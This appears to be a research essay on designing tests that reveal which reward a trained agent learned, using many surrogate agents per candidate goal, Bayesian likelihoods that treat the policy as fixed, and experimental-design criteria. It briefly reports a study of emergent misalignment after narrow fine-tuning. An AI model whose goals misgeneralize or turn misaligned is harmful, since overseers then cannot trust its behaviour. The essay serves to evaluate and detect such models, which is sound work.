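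When surrogates disagree, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the split. If 8 of 10 cheese-trained surrogates go to the cheese, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 44% to 97%. With 80 of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. If the share for corner-trained surrogates is known to be 20%, the test is worth 0.28 bits when the true cheese-trained share is 80%. But the results from ten surrogates are consistent with anything from 0.05 to 0.53 bits.

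Small samples also make useless tests look good. If half of the agents go to the cheese in some maze whichever reward they trained on, and each agent always does the same thing there, the maze gives no information about the goal. But with one surrogate per goal, the two surrogates go to different places half the time, and the maze then appears to give a full bit. With n surrogates per goal, the chance that each goal's surrogates all act alike and the two groups act differently is 2 × 0.25ⁿ. If the investigator screens 100 such mazes, about 50 will appear to separate the goals perfectly with one surrogate per goal, about 3 with three, and most likely none with five. Five surrogates per goal are therefore enough to avoid the worst mistakes in choosing a test, but far too few to detect rare behavior.

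All these figures assume independent surrogates, but ten fine-tunings of one pretrained model are not independent when the target comes from another pretrained model. In Yang and Park's setting, the pretraining seed accounts for 73.6% of the variance, so averaging ten such surrogates is only as precise as averaging 1.3 independent ones. Averaging ten surrogates made from two fine-tunings each of five pretrained models is as precise as averaging about 5.8 independent ones.

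The best division of a budget depends on the costs. If one pretraining run costs C, one fine-tuning run costs c, and pretraining accounts for a share s of the variance, the most precise average comes from about

√( (C/c) × (1 − s)/s )

fine-tunings of each pretrained model. Yang and Park's pretraining took about 20 times as many steps as their fine-tuning, which gives two or three. If pretraining cost 1,000 times as much, the formula would give 19. In both cases the investigator still needs several pretrained models, since no number of fine-tunings can show how one pretraining run differs from the next.

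### More surrogates or more goals

The same number of training runs can also cover more goals, with fewer surrogates for each. With 40 runs, an investigator can train 20 surrogates on each of two goals or 5 on each of eight. A behavior that appears in one in five surrogates for a goal would be missed 1% of the time with 20 surrogates and 33% of the time with 5.

The longer list is probably the better choice at first. If a goal has too few surrogates to estimate its frequencies well, the investigator can train more later, but no test result can raise the probability of a goal that isn't on the list. After a first round with about five surrogates per goal, the investigator can use the rest of the budget on goals that are still plausible and whose surrogates disagree.

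Training more surrogates for one goal can also lengthen the list of candidate goals. Among Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, disagreement between seeds pointed to a third possibility, that an agent follows one color channel of the image. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, the investigator can pool the cheese-trained and corner-trained surrogates, which doubles the sample without training more agents.

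### Training policies to be different

Retraining finds rare behavior slowly, because most runs produce behavior already seen in earlier runs. Another approach is to train a set of policies that must all do well on the reward and differ from one another. Structured maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does this with a single network that takes a label z as an extra input. The agent receives the usual reward, plus a bonus if its total reward is within ε of the best. The bonus depends on how well a second network can predict z from the situations the agent visits, so each label comes to produce a recognizably different near-optimal policy. Later methods replace the second network with a direct measure of how differently two policies distribute their time across situations.

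If the investigator in the cheese maze example rewards differences only in the training mazes, ten labels will probably produce ten routes to the same corner. To find differences in goal, they have to reward differences in mazes with displaced cheese, while still requiring a near-perfect score in the training mazes. The training score doesn't limit behavior when the cheese is displaced, so the method then shows how much the training reward leaves open, which is a far wider range of behavior than ordinary training would produce.

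Diversity training also doesn't show how likely each behavior is. Suppose 95% of ordinary cheese-trained agents go to the displaced cheese and 5% go to the corner, while corner-trained agents always go to the corner. Diversity training with two labels may well return one cheese-trained agent that goes to the cheese and one that goes to the corner. An investigator who reads this as an even split will expect 0.31 bits of information from the test, when the correct figure is 0.86. If the target then walks to the corner, they will assign "cheese" a probability of 33%, when it should be about 5%.

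The two approaches work better together, because diversity training can suggest behaviors to look for and ordinary retraining can put an upper bound on how common they are. If a behavior turns up in the diverse set but in none of 100 ordinary surrogates, its rate among such surrogates is probably below 3%.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to reach different outcomes from one narrow fine-tuning task by changing how the learning rate varied over time. None of the strong runs was better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss, which suggests that changing the learning rate produces a fairly small spread for that task. In the same study, the models' internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning predicted their detailed alignment scores afterward, which again suggests that the starting model is important.

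### Weighting surrogates when the target's training is partly known

Often the investigator knows some of the target's training and can only guess at the rest. The prediction for a goal is then an average over the possible training recipes, each weighted by its probability:

P(outcome | goal) = Σ_r P(recipe r | goal, what is known) × P(outcome | goal, recipe r).

Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 70% chance that 5% of the target's training mazes had displaced cheese, and a 30% chance that none did. They train ten cheese surrogates under each recipe. In the test, nine of the ten trained with displaced cheese go to the displaced cheese, as do two of the ten trained without it. Weighting these rates by the investigator's probabilities gives a prediction of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A simple average of all 20 surrogates would give 0.55, because it weights the recipes by how many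 surrogates were trained under each, and not by how likely the investigator thinks each one is.

The weights are judgments, so it helps to check how much the prediction depends on them. The prediction is 0.55 with the first recipe at 50% and 0.83 with it at 90%. If a test looks useful over this whole range, the investigator doesn't need to settle on exact weights. Otherwise, learning more about how the target was trained may help more than training another batch of surrogates.

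The probability of a recipe can also depend on the goal. A developer who wanted the mouse to find cheese would have had reason to move the cheese around in training, while one who wanted it to reach the corner would not. The recipe weights should then differ between the cheese surrogates and the corner surrogates.

The investigator can also give more weight to surrogates that resemble the target in ways they can already observe, such as training score. Surrogates that do much worse than the target in ordinary mazes should certainly count for less, but the score is a weak guide among surrogates that do about equally well. In Yang and Park's experiment, only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 that did well on the test, about as many as a random choice would give.

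Internal measurements did somewhat better. Before any fine-tuning, Yang and Park trained a linear readout on each pretrained model to extract the answer to the new task. The top tenth of models by this measure contained 7 of the 15 good models. An investigator with access to the target's internals could weight surrogates by such a measurement, but more than half of the good models would still fall outside the top tenth.

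## The unknown policy stays the same from test to test

Whatever weights the investigator gives the surrogates, the result for a single test is one probability per outcome. If eight of ten equally weighted cheese surrogates go to the displaced cheese, the predicted probability that an agent with their training goes there is 0.8. The other 0.2 reflects uncertainty about which policy the target agent's single training run produced, not random error that varies between tests and can be averaged out. If that run produced a mouse that always walks to the corner of this maze, the mouse will walk to the corner in every repeat of the test.

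Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe the same mistake in predicting people. In their example, a person can walk to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A for four days. Under Boltzmann rationality, the most common model of a nearly rational person, the probability of a walk grows exponentially with its reward, and each walk is a separate random choice. If the investigator already knows the reward, the four walks don't change the forecast for day five, which is still route B. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person picks a policy once, with a probability that grows exponentially with the policy's average reward, and then keeps to it. Four walks along route A make policies that favor A more likely, so the forecast becomes route A.

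The two models were tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted a player's next action no better than random guessing. The model with a persistent policy did nearly as well as a network trained on many recordings of human play, although it had only one game of less than three minutes to adapt to each player.

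A trained agent should be at least as consistent as a person if its weights stay fixed during testing and it carries no memory from one run to the next. Its actions can still vary because its policy may choose them at random, but the probabilities stay the same in every run.

### One prediction that fits two situations

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a coin. One forecaster believes that each toss has a 2/3 chance of heads. Another believes that the coin always lands on the same side, with a 2/3 chance that this side is heads. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss. For ten tails in a row, the first gives a probability of 1/3¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives 1/3.

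A prediction of 0.8 for the mouse has the same ambiguity. Every cheese surrogate might go to the cheese in 80% of its runs, or 80% of the surrogates might go there every time. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from not knowing a fact epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that averaging a prediction over several hypotheses hides which kind it contains. An investigator who records only the 0.8 therefore loses the information needed to interpret a second run.

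### The likelihood of several results

Let π_i be the surrogates for a goal G, with weights w_i that add up to 1, and let P(x | π_i, e) be the frequency with which surrogate i produces outcome x in test e. The likelihood of one result is the weighted average

P(x | G, e) = Σ_i w_i P(x | π_i, e).

For n results x₁ to x_n in tests e₁ to e_n, the likelihood is

P(x₁, …, x_n | G) = Σ_i w_i [P(x₁ | π_i, e₁) × … × P(x_n | π_i, e_n)].

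The multiplication comes first because, for any one policy, the runs differ only by chance and are independent of each other. The averaging comes last because the investigator doesn't know the target's policy but does know that it stays the same throughout. Jones and Meng (2019), in *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design*, treat any hypothesis that covers several possibilities in this way, averaging the likelihood of the data within each hypothesis before comparing the hypotheses.

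The mistake is to average first and multiply afterward:

[Σ_i w_i P(x₁ | π_i, e₁)] × … × [Σ_i w_i P(x_n | π_i, e_n)].

This formula draws a new policy for every test, as if someone retrained the mouse between runs. It gives the right answer for a single result and when all the surrogates for a goal behave alike, so the error can be easy to miss.

Suppose the two goals are equally likely beforehand, each surrogate acts the same way every time, and 80% of the cheese surrogates and 20% of the corner surrogates go to the displaced cheese. If the target goes to the cheese, the probability that its goal is the cheese rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

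The investigator now repeats the test until the target has gone to the cheese ten times. Each surrogate that went there once would have done so all ten times, so the nine extra runs leave the likelihoods at 0.8 and 0.2 and the probability of "cheese" at 0.8. Averaging over the surrogates first gives likelihoods of 0.8¹⁰ and 0.2¹⁰ instead. Their ratio is more than a million to one, which puts the probability of "cheese" at 0.999999.

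### Different tests

Three different mazes should be more informative than three runs in one maze, but how much more depends on whether the same surrogates deviate in each. Suppose the frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2 in each maze, there are 125 surrogates for each goal, and the target goes to the cheese all three times.

If a surrogate's behavior in one maze is unrelated to its behavior in the others, 64 of the 125 cheese surrogates (0.8³) go to the cheese in all three mazes, and so does 1 of the 125 corner surrogates (0.2³). The probability of "cheese" is then 64/65, or about 0.985. If the same surrogates deviate in every maze, 100 cheese surrogates and 25 corner surrogates go to the cheese all three times, and the probability is 0.8, the same as after one test.

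The probability of "cheese" can be even lower. Suppose each cheese surrogate has at most one blind spot, and a different 25 of them miss the cheese in each maze, so only 50 reach it in all three. Suppose also that the same 25 corner surrogates go to the cheese every time. The probability of "cheese" is then 50/75, or 0.67, which is lower than it was after the first result alone. If instead no corner surrogate goes to the cheese in all three mazes, the probability is 1. The frequencies in each separate maze are the same in all of these cases.

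The investigator therefore has to run every surrogate on every test and keep each surrogate's results separate, because averaging across surrogates on each test loses information the investigator needs. Wen and colleagues prove a related result for a predictor that learns from one observation at a time. Even if it is scored only on predicting the next observation, it does well only if it retains much of the information about how observations depend on one another.

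Experiments with language models show that deviations can be strongly related. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several kinds of model with ten seeds each and measured how accuracy on various sets of questions changed with the seed. The variance of a total score is the sum of the variances of the separate answers and the covariances between them. On the unstable sets of questions, the covariances made up most of the variance. They would have been zero if the seed had affected each answer independently.

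One model's accuracy on a set of questions about numbers, the most extreme case, varied 27 times as much across seeds as its accuracy on ordinary questions, after adjusting for the size of the set. A seed that led to one wrong answer tended to lead to many similar ones. By the same logic, three mazes that test different skills are worth more than three that differ only in small details, which are probably worth little more than one.

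### What early results reveal about the policy

The investigator can also work out the likelihood of several results one result at a time. After each result, the investigator updates the surrogates' weights within each goal by Bayes' rule and uses the new weights to predict the next one.

When the target goes to the cheese in the first run, the weights of all the cheese surrogates that would have gone to the corner fall to zero. Under "cheese", the predicted probability that the target goes to the cheese in a second run therefore rises from 0.8 to 1. Under "corner", only the unusual surrogates that go to the cheese remain, so the prediction is also 1. The second run is therefore worth nothing, but an investigator who goes on using 0.8 and 0.2 will expect 0.28 bits from it, the same as from the first.

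Jones and Meng set out the general rule that the expected information from two tests equals the expected information from the first plus the expected information from the second given the first. Adding up the expected information from each test on its own is not generally correct.

This can also help the investigator. Suppose that the surrogates that go to the wrong place, whichever goal they trained on, start by going left in an ordinary maze with the cheese in the corner, while all the others start by going up. Watching the target in that maze gives 0 bits about its goal, because 20% of the surrogates for each goal go left. But it shows whether the target is one of those that go to the wrong place. A later walk to the displaced cheese then means that the goal is cheese if the target went up, and the corner if it went left. The displaced cheese test gives 0.28 bits on its own and a full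 bit after the ordinary maze.

The numbers are invented, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents offer a realistic case. An agent's choice between a red line and a green line seems to show which color grid of the image the agent relies on, though it cannot show whether the agent prefers shape or color. Which grid the agent relies on affects how to interpret its later choice between a line and a gem.

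### Which part of the variance repetition reduces

Write X = 1 if the mouse goes to the cheese and X = 0 if it doesn't. Let m_π be the probability that a mouse with policy π goes to the cheese, and let m_G be the average of m_π over the surrogates for goal G. The variance of X is then the sum of three parts:

Var(X) = Var(m_G) + E[Var(m_π | G)] + E[Var(X | π)].

Var(m_G) is the variance between goals, which makes a test useful. E[Var(m_π | G)] is the variance between surrogates of one goal, and E[Var(X | π)] is the variance between runs of one policy. Averaging n runs of the target divides the variance between runs by n and leaves the other two unchanged.

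The table compares three sets of surrogates that all predict 0.8 and 0.2 for a single run. In the mixed set, half of the cheese surrogates always go to the cheese and the other half go there in 60% of runs. Half of the corner surrogates never go to the cheese and the other half go there in 40% of runs.

| Surrogates | Between goals | Between surrogates of one goal | Between runs of one policy | Between runs, average of ten | Probability of "cheese" after ten runs to the cheese |
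|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each always acts the same way | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mixed | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.9999 |
| All surrogates for a goal have the same frequency | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.999999 |

The total variance of a single run is 0.25 in every row, so an investigator who runs each surrogate once cannot tell which row applies. With several runs per surrogate, the investigator can estimate the split. The variance of the surrogates' observed frequencies equals the variance between surrogates plus the variance between runs of the same surrogate divided by the number of runs per surrogate. Subtracting the second term, which is due to chance, leaves an estimate of the variance between surrogates.

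Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, apply this kind of split to comparisons of medical imaging methods. When someone compares methods A and B on n test images, the squared standard error of the difference in their scores is

(s_A² + s_B² − 2 s_A s_B r)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here s_A and s_B measure how much each method's score varies from image to image, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and δ_A and δ_B measure how much each score varies with the random seed. The seed terms aren't divided by n, so more test images don't reduce them.

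Sanchez and colleagues take δ to be one percentage point for both methods, based on earlier studies. If A then beats B by one point, there is about a 24% chance that A isn't really the better method, even with an unlimited number of images. They warn that the estimates of δ come from small datasets and may be too high for large ones. But the formula has the same form whatever the size of δ, and it also applies to a target agent that runs through the same maze thousands of times.

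### The policy as a nuisance variable

A nuisance variable is an unknown that affects a test's result but is not what the test is meant to find out. For an investigator who wants to know the mouse's goal, the exact policy is a nuisance variable. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (Feng and Marzouk, 2019) gives an example from chemistry, where an experiment's outcome may depend on many reaction rates although the chemist cares about only a few.

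A nuisance variable can stay fixed across measurements or take a new value for each one, and the formulas have to match the case. *Small-Noise Approximation for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design with Nuisance Uncertainty* (Bartuska, Espath and Tempone, 2023) considers electrical measurements that reveal the direction of the fibers in a composite material, with the material's conductivity as the nuisance. Its derivation replaces an average of products over the repeated measurements with a product of averages. With more than one measurement, this is exact only if the conductivity changes at random each time. The paper does allow for a nuisance that nobody can learn about, but the conductivity of one piece of material would normally stay the same. *Laplace-Based Strategies for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design with Nuisance Uncertainty* (Bartuska, Espath and Tempone, 2024) assumes a nuisance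 that the experimenter can learn about, and averages the joint likelihood of all the measurements over that nuisance. This approach fits a trained agent, whose policy stays the same from test to test.

The information in a test divides between the goal and the policy. Write H(X) for the entropy of the outcome, H(X | G) for its average entropy once the investigator knows the goal, and H(X | G, π) for its average entropy once they know the policy too. The expected information about goal and policy together is

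H(X) − H(X | G, π) = [H(X) − H(X | G)] + [H(X | G) − H(X | G, π)].

The equation holds because H(X | G) is subtracted once and added once. H(X) − H(X | G) is the expected information about the goal, and H(X | G) − H(X | G, π) is the expected information about the policy given the goal. So

information about goal and policy = information about the goal + information about the policy given the goal.

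If the predictions are 0.8 and 0.2 and each surrogate always acts the same way, H(X) is 1 bit, H(X | G) is 0.72 and H(X | G, π) is 0. The test gives 1 bit in total, 0.72 about the policy and 0.28 about the goal. If each surrogate goes to the cheese at random, with the probability predicted for its goal, H(X | G, π) is also 0.72, so the total is 0.28 bits, all of it about the goal. A test in which half of the surrogates for each goal always go to the cheese and the other half never do gives 1 bit about the policy and nothing about the goal. An investigator who maximizes the total would rate it as highly as a test that reveals the goal with certainty.

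Feng and Marzouk show how far apart the best designs can be. An experimenter sets a dial d between 0 and 1 and gets two measurements. One is d times the quantity of interest θ, and the other is (1 − d) times the nuisance η, each with an independent random error of variance σ². Beforehand, θ and η are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected information about θ alone is

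½ log₂(1 + d²/σ²),

which is largest at d = 1, where the experimenter measures only θ. The expected information about both is

½ log₂(1 + d²/σ²) + ½ log₂(1 + (1 − d)²/σ²),

which is largest at d = 1/2, provided that σ² is less than 1/8. With σ² = 0.01, the setting d = 1/2 gives 4.70 bits in total, compared with 3.33 bits at d = 1. But it gives only 2.35 bits about θ, compared with 3.33. Someone who cares only about θ and maximizes the total loses almost a bit.

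In this example, learning η does not help in learning θ because each has its own measurement, whereas a single walk reflects both a mouse's goal and its policy. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) studies tests of this second kind. In its simplest example, the result is θx₁ + ψx₂ plus a random error, where θ is the quantity of interest, ψ is the nuisance, and the investigator chooses x₁ and x₂.

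Suppose that θ is 0 and ψ is 3, but the investigator expects both to be near 0, with a variance of 1 each, and the random error also has a variance of 1. With x₁ = x₂ = 1, a typical result is 3, which moves the best estimate of θ from the correct value, 0, to 1. Repeating the test many times moves the estimate further, to 1.5, because the repeats determine only the sum of θ and ψ, which is 3, and the investigator splits it evenly. A few tests with x₁ = 0 would measure ψ by itself and correct the error.

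Sloman and colleagues call this negative interference. They prove that it can be arbitrarily large when there is no limit on how wrong the investigator's beliefs about the nuisance can be, and that a lower bound on the underlying bias falls as those beliefs get closer to the truth. In the maze, it can happen when the investigator's surrogates don't represent the target's training. Suppose the target learned from the cheese reward but saw so little displaced cheese that most agents with its training go to the corner. If the investigator's cheese surrogates saw plenty of it, the investigator will take the target's walk to the corner as strong evidence that it learned from the corner reward. More walks in the same maze will not correct this, but a test that shows how much displaced cheese the target saw in training might.

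### Estimating the pattern from few surrogates

One objection is that nobody can estimate the joint pattern. Ten tests with two outcomes each have 1,024 possible patterns of results, and ten surrogates that each respond the same way every time can show at most ten of them. If the target's pattern matches none of these, its likelihood is zero under every goal, and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

The objection is right about the full table of patterns, and training enough surrogates to fill it is infeasible. But multiplying the averages doesn't solve the problem, since it assumes that deviations in different runs are unrelated. A better option is a model with few unknowns that still allows deviations to persist across runs.

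One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each surrogate its own frequency of going to the cheese and needs two numbers per goal. These are the average frequency m and a persistence ρ, which is 0 if all surrogates have the same frequency and 1 if each always acts the same way. After k results in a row at the cheese, the probability that the next one is also at the cheese is

(m(1 − ρ) + kρ) / (1 − ρ + kρ).

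This equals m when k = 0, and for every k when ρ = 0. The table shows the resulting probability of "cheese" when m is 0.8 for cheese surrogates and 0.2 for corner surrogates.

| Persistence ρ | After 3 results at the cheese | After 10 results at the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 0.999999 |
| 0.1 | 0.966 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.884 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Even a rough value of ρ is therefore much better than assuming 0. It is also easier to estimate than the full pattern, because ten tests form 45 pairs that all provide evidence about the same number. But the model treats every pair of tests as equally related, so it can't represent the case where each cheese surrogate has a different blind spot and later results at the cheese lowered the probability of "cheese". An investigator can allow for more structure by using one value of ρ for similar mazes and a lower one for dissimilar mazes.

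Laidlaw and Dragan's more flexible solution is to train a single network that receives a short list of random numbers along with the current situation, so that each list produces a different policy. They used two numbers in a small grid where a person carries apples from a tree to a basket around an obstacle. After training, one number controlled the person's route to the tree and the other controlled the route back. Observing six actions was enough to predict which way the person would go next. With a network like this, the investigator has to infer only a few numbers about the target instead of a whole policy.

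But Laidlaw and Dragan's network learns to produce policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another, so it has the same drawback as diversity training. To get the frequencies right, one would have to fit the random numbers to the behavior of agents from separate training runs.

Research on image classifiers gives some reason to think that a small model can capture joint patterns. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a standard classifier with a small added network made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, with fewer weights in total than two of them. The added network hardly changed the predictions for single images. The comparison concerns uncertainty about image labels, so it doesn't show that such an addition would reproduce the differences between agents trained with different seeds.

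Any of these models needs checking on several results at once. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compared prediction methods and found clear differences in quality when it scored ten predictions together, but not when it scored them one at a time. An investigator can do a similar check by leaving out one surrogate, fitting the model to the others, and measuring how much probability the model gives to the left-out surrogate's whole row of results.

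The target may still behave like none of the surrogates. A simple precaution is to give each goal an extra policy that picks outcomes at random, with a weight of, say, 5%. If the target goes to the cheese ten times out of ten, the extra policy barely matters, and the probability of "cheese" stays at 0.8. If the target goes there seven times out of ten, no surrogate that always acts the same way can explain it, and only the random policies remain. The probability of "cheese" then returns to 0.5, which is a sign that the surrogates are a poor match for the target.

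## Choosing tests that tell goals apart despite differences among surrogates

After running every surrogate on every available test and keeping the results separate, the investigator has to choose a test for the target. Several rules for choosing seem equally sensible but can rank the same tests in opposite orders.

Suppose an investigator has three mazes with displaced cheese and many surrogates for each of two goals, which the investigator considers equally likely. Each surrogate always goes to the same place in a given maze, so all the variation within a goal comes from differences between surrogates. "Goal" here means the reward that the target learned from, so each goal's surrogates include some that misgeneralized.

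| Test | Cheese surrogates that go to the cheese | Corner surrogates that go to the cheese | Information about the goal (bits) | Information about goal and policy together (bits) | Wrong guesses after one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.278 | 1 | 20% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 60% | 0% | 0.396 | 0.881 | 20% |

The last column shows how often the investigator would be wrong if they ran the target once and then guessed the more probable goal.

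### Information about the goal or about the whole policy

Maze C gives the most information about the goal. No corner surrogate goes to the cheese there, so if the target does, its goal must be the cheese. The investigator will see this result 30% of the time. If the target goes to the corner instead, the probability that its goal is the cheese falls to 2/7, or about 29%. In maze A, the investigator ends up 80% sure of one goal or the other whichever way the target goes, and in maze B the probabilities stay at one half.

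An investigator who maximizes the information about goal and policy together would choose A or B and rank C last. Someone trying to learn the goal can easily adopt this rule by accident, either by treating every surrogate as a separate hypothesis or by looking for the maze where the surrogates as a whole disagree most. In A and B, half of all the surrogates go to the cheese, which is as much disagreement as two outcomes allow, but in B the disagreement has nothing to do with the goal.

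Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) warn of a similar mistake in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, where a person answers the questions. Their system asks the designer of an AI agent to choose between candidate reward functions and infers from the answers what the designer wants. It picks each question by how much information the answer is expected to give about the true reward. Choosing only by uncertainty about the answer would favor questions that the designer answers erratically. In simulations of a flight-booking assistant and a grid world, questions chosen by expected information led to better decisions in new environments than random questions did.

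For a trained agent, the expected information has to be calculated from the prediction for each goal, averaged over its surrogates. Calculating it from the individual surrogates gives 1 bit in maze A instead of 0.278, because each surrogate on its own is perfectly predictable. Mindermann and colleagues don't face this choice, because they calculate the behavior for each reward by planning, which gives one policy per reward.

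### How costly the mistakes are

The gap between the two averages is 60 percentage points in both A and C, so an investigator who compares only the averages will rate these mazes equally. That rating is correct if the investigator has to guess the goal after a single run and all wrong guesses are equally bad. With two equally likely goals and two outcomes, the error rate is (1 − gap)/2, which is 20% in both mazes.

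*Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification* (Hainy, Price and colleagues, 2019) treats both the error rate and the information as legitimate aims for an experiment that chooses between statistical models. For either aim, it first averages each model's predictions over that model's unknown parameters, as the investigator averages over the surrogates for a goal. It also mentions a more general version that gives each kind of mistake its own penalty.

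Maze C can be a better test than maze A when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that wrongly concluding "cheese" has a loss of 5 and wrongly concluding "corner" has a loss of 1. Without a test, the investigator should conclude "corner", with an average loss of 0.5. If the agent walks to the cheese in maze A, there is still a 20% chance that its goal is the corner, so the average loss is 1 for concluding "cheese" and 0.8 for concluding "corner". The investigator should therefore conclude "corner" whatever the agent does, which makes the test useless. In maze C, a walk to the cheese leaves no doubt that the goal is the cheese, and the test reduces the average loss to 0.2.

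In maze A, the investigator's guess is wrong 20% of the time whichever goal is the true one. In maze C, it is never wrong if the goal is the corner but wrong 40% of the time if the goal is the cheese. Someone who will run only one test and wants to limit the error rate under every goal should therefore choose A.

### What one surrogate per goal would show

With a single surrogate for each goal, the useless maze B appears to be a perfect 1-bit test half the time. Maze C appears to be one 60% of the time, and maze A 68% of the time.

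In 4% of cases in maze A, the cheese surrogate goes to the corner and the corner surrogate goes to the cheese. The investigator then takes going to the cheese as evidence that the target has the corner goal, and vice versa. This can't happen in maze C, where no corner surrogate goes to the cheese.

### Dropping the surrogates that misgeneralized

Filtering out the surrogates that went to the wrong place for their reward raises the expected information in maze A from 0.278 bits to 1 bit. This filtering is appropriate only if we want to know which goal the target pursues, rather than which reward it learned from.

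The same filter also raises mazes B and C to 1 bit, which removes the differences between the tests. This would mislead an investigator who wants to know which reward the target learned from. After seeing the target walk to the cheese in maze B, they would be certain that it had trained on the cheese reward, when the evidence leaves the probability at one half.

The full bit also assumes that the target is equally likely to pursue the cheese or the corner. Judging by the surrogates, only 30% of agents go to the cheese in maze C if the two rewards are equally likely. An investigator who starts from 30% has 0.881 bits of uncertainty about which goal the target pursues, so no test can provide more information than that.

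### Predicting another copy of the same network

It is unclear whether anyone has trained several surrogates for each candidate goal in order to choose tests for an AI agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained hundreds of agents on the same reward, and Brown and Young trained nearly 300 on different sequences of goals, but both did so to study those agents, not to plan tests of another one.

The closest precedent comes from research on human vision. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, compared neural networks as models of how people judge the difference between two faces. Very different networks predicted people's judgments of ordinary faces about equally well, so the researchers designed sets of artificial faces on which the networks would make different predictions. The networks correspond to the surrogates in the maze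 example, and the people to the target.

The study used six networks with the same architecture. One had learned to recognize objects, two to identify faces, and two to compress and reconstruct pictures of faces. The sixth had learned inverse rendering, or working out the settings of the graphics program that had drawn a face. People saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged the pairs along a line from "identical" to "maximally different". For a network, the predicted difference between two faces is the squared distance between its internal responses to them. The match between two sets of judgments is their correlation across the six pairs, averaged over 12 such trials.

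Golan and colleagues trained three copies of every network, each from different random initial weights. To score a set of faces, they let one copy of a network stand in for the person. They measure how well another copy of the same network predicts it, and subtract how well the best rival network predicts it. The score for the whole set is

U = Σ_m p(m) × f(match with another copy of m − match with the best rival of m),

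where p(m) is the probability that network m is the best model. If two copies of a network disagree about a set of faces, neither predicts the other well, so the set gets a low score even if both copies differ from every rival. This keeps the method from mistaking the effects of the random seed for differences between kinds of network.

The function f(x) = −e^(−10x) gives more weight to increases in a narrow lead than to increases in a wide one. Raising a network's lead over its best rival from −0.1 to 0 improves the score by 1.72, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 improves it by only 0.01. In simulations, using this function recovered the correct network more often than using the lead itself.

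Each network has 16 layers that could correspond to human judgment, and nobody knows in advance which one does. Golan and colleagues treat the layer as a nuisance variable. Neighboring layers respond similarly, so if every layer counted as a separate model, much of the experiment's power would go into telling apart layers of the same network. Their score averages over which layer produced the judgments, and it uses the best-fitting layer of both the correct network and each rival. A set of faces therefore scores well only if no layer of any rival fits the judgments nearly as well as the correct network does. The investigator in the maze example treats the policy in much the same way, except that they average over the surrogates for every goal, including the rival.

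The recovery test used three copies of each network. While designing the faces, the researchers used one copy for predictions and a second to stand in for the person. They then had the third copy, which played no part in the design, produce the judgments with varying amounts of random error, and checked whether the method identified the right network. It did so more often with the designed faces than with random faces or with pairs chosen to cover a wide range of differences, especially when the errors were large. Because the third copy was held out, the test shows whether the faces separate the kinds of network or only the particular copies used to design them.

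Golan and colleagues then tested 90 people, 30 on each kind of face set. With random faces and evenly spaced faces, no network predicted people's judgments significantly better than all the others. With the designed faces, the inverse rendering network did significantly better than the other five, and the result held for another 30 people shown a second designed set. The researchers note that this network had an advantage because it had trained on faces from the same graphics program that produced the test faces.

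The experiment is good evidence that the choice of tests can decide whether models can be told apart, but weaker evidence that several copies of each network are necessary. When the researchers designed the faces with a single copy of each network, recovery was only slightly less accurate. A single copy always predicts itself perfectly, and the design exploits that copy's quirks. The small loss of accuracy suggests that in this case the quirks were minor compared with the differences between kinds of network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, which split about evenly on some tests, are a harder case.

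In the maze example, the rule can use the rate at which two surrogates go to the same place instead of the correlation. In maze A, two cheese surrogates match 68% of the time, and a cheese surrogate and a corner surrogate match 32% of the time, so the lead is 0.36 for the cheese. It is also 0.36 for the corner. In maze C, the lead is 0.12 for the cheese and 0.60 for the corner. The average lead is always the square of the gap between the two shares, here 0.6² = 0.36, so the two mazes would tie without the function f.

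Applied to the average rates over many pairs of surrogates, f gives maze A a score of −0.03, maze C −0.15 and maze B −1. Maze C ranks above maze A by information about the goal, but f reverses that order because it penalizes the narrow lead for "cheese" in maze C. Maze A is fairly reliable under both goals, whereas maze C is perfectly reliable under one and weak under the other.

### Tests on which two trained networks disagree

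The 2022 method grew out of an earlier one, described in *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020), that used a single copy of each network. A controversial stimulus is an image that two networks classify differently. A computer program starts from random noise and gradually changes the image until, for example, network 1 detects a 7 but not a 3, and network 2 detects a 3 but not a 7. The image's score is the smallest of four numbers: the two probabilities that should be high, and one minus each of the two that should be low. The researchers kept only images that scored at least 0.75.

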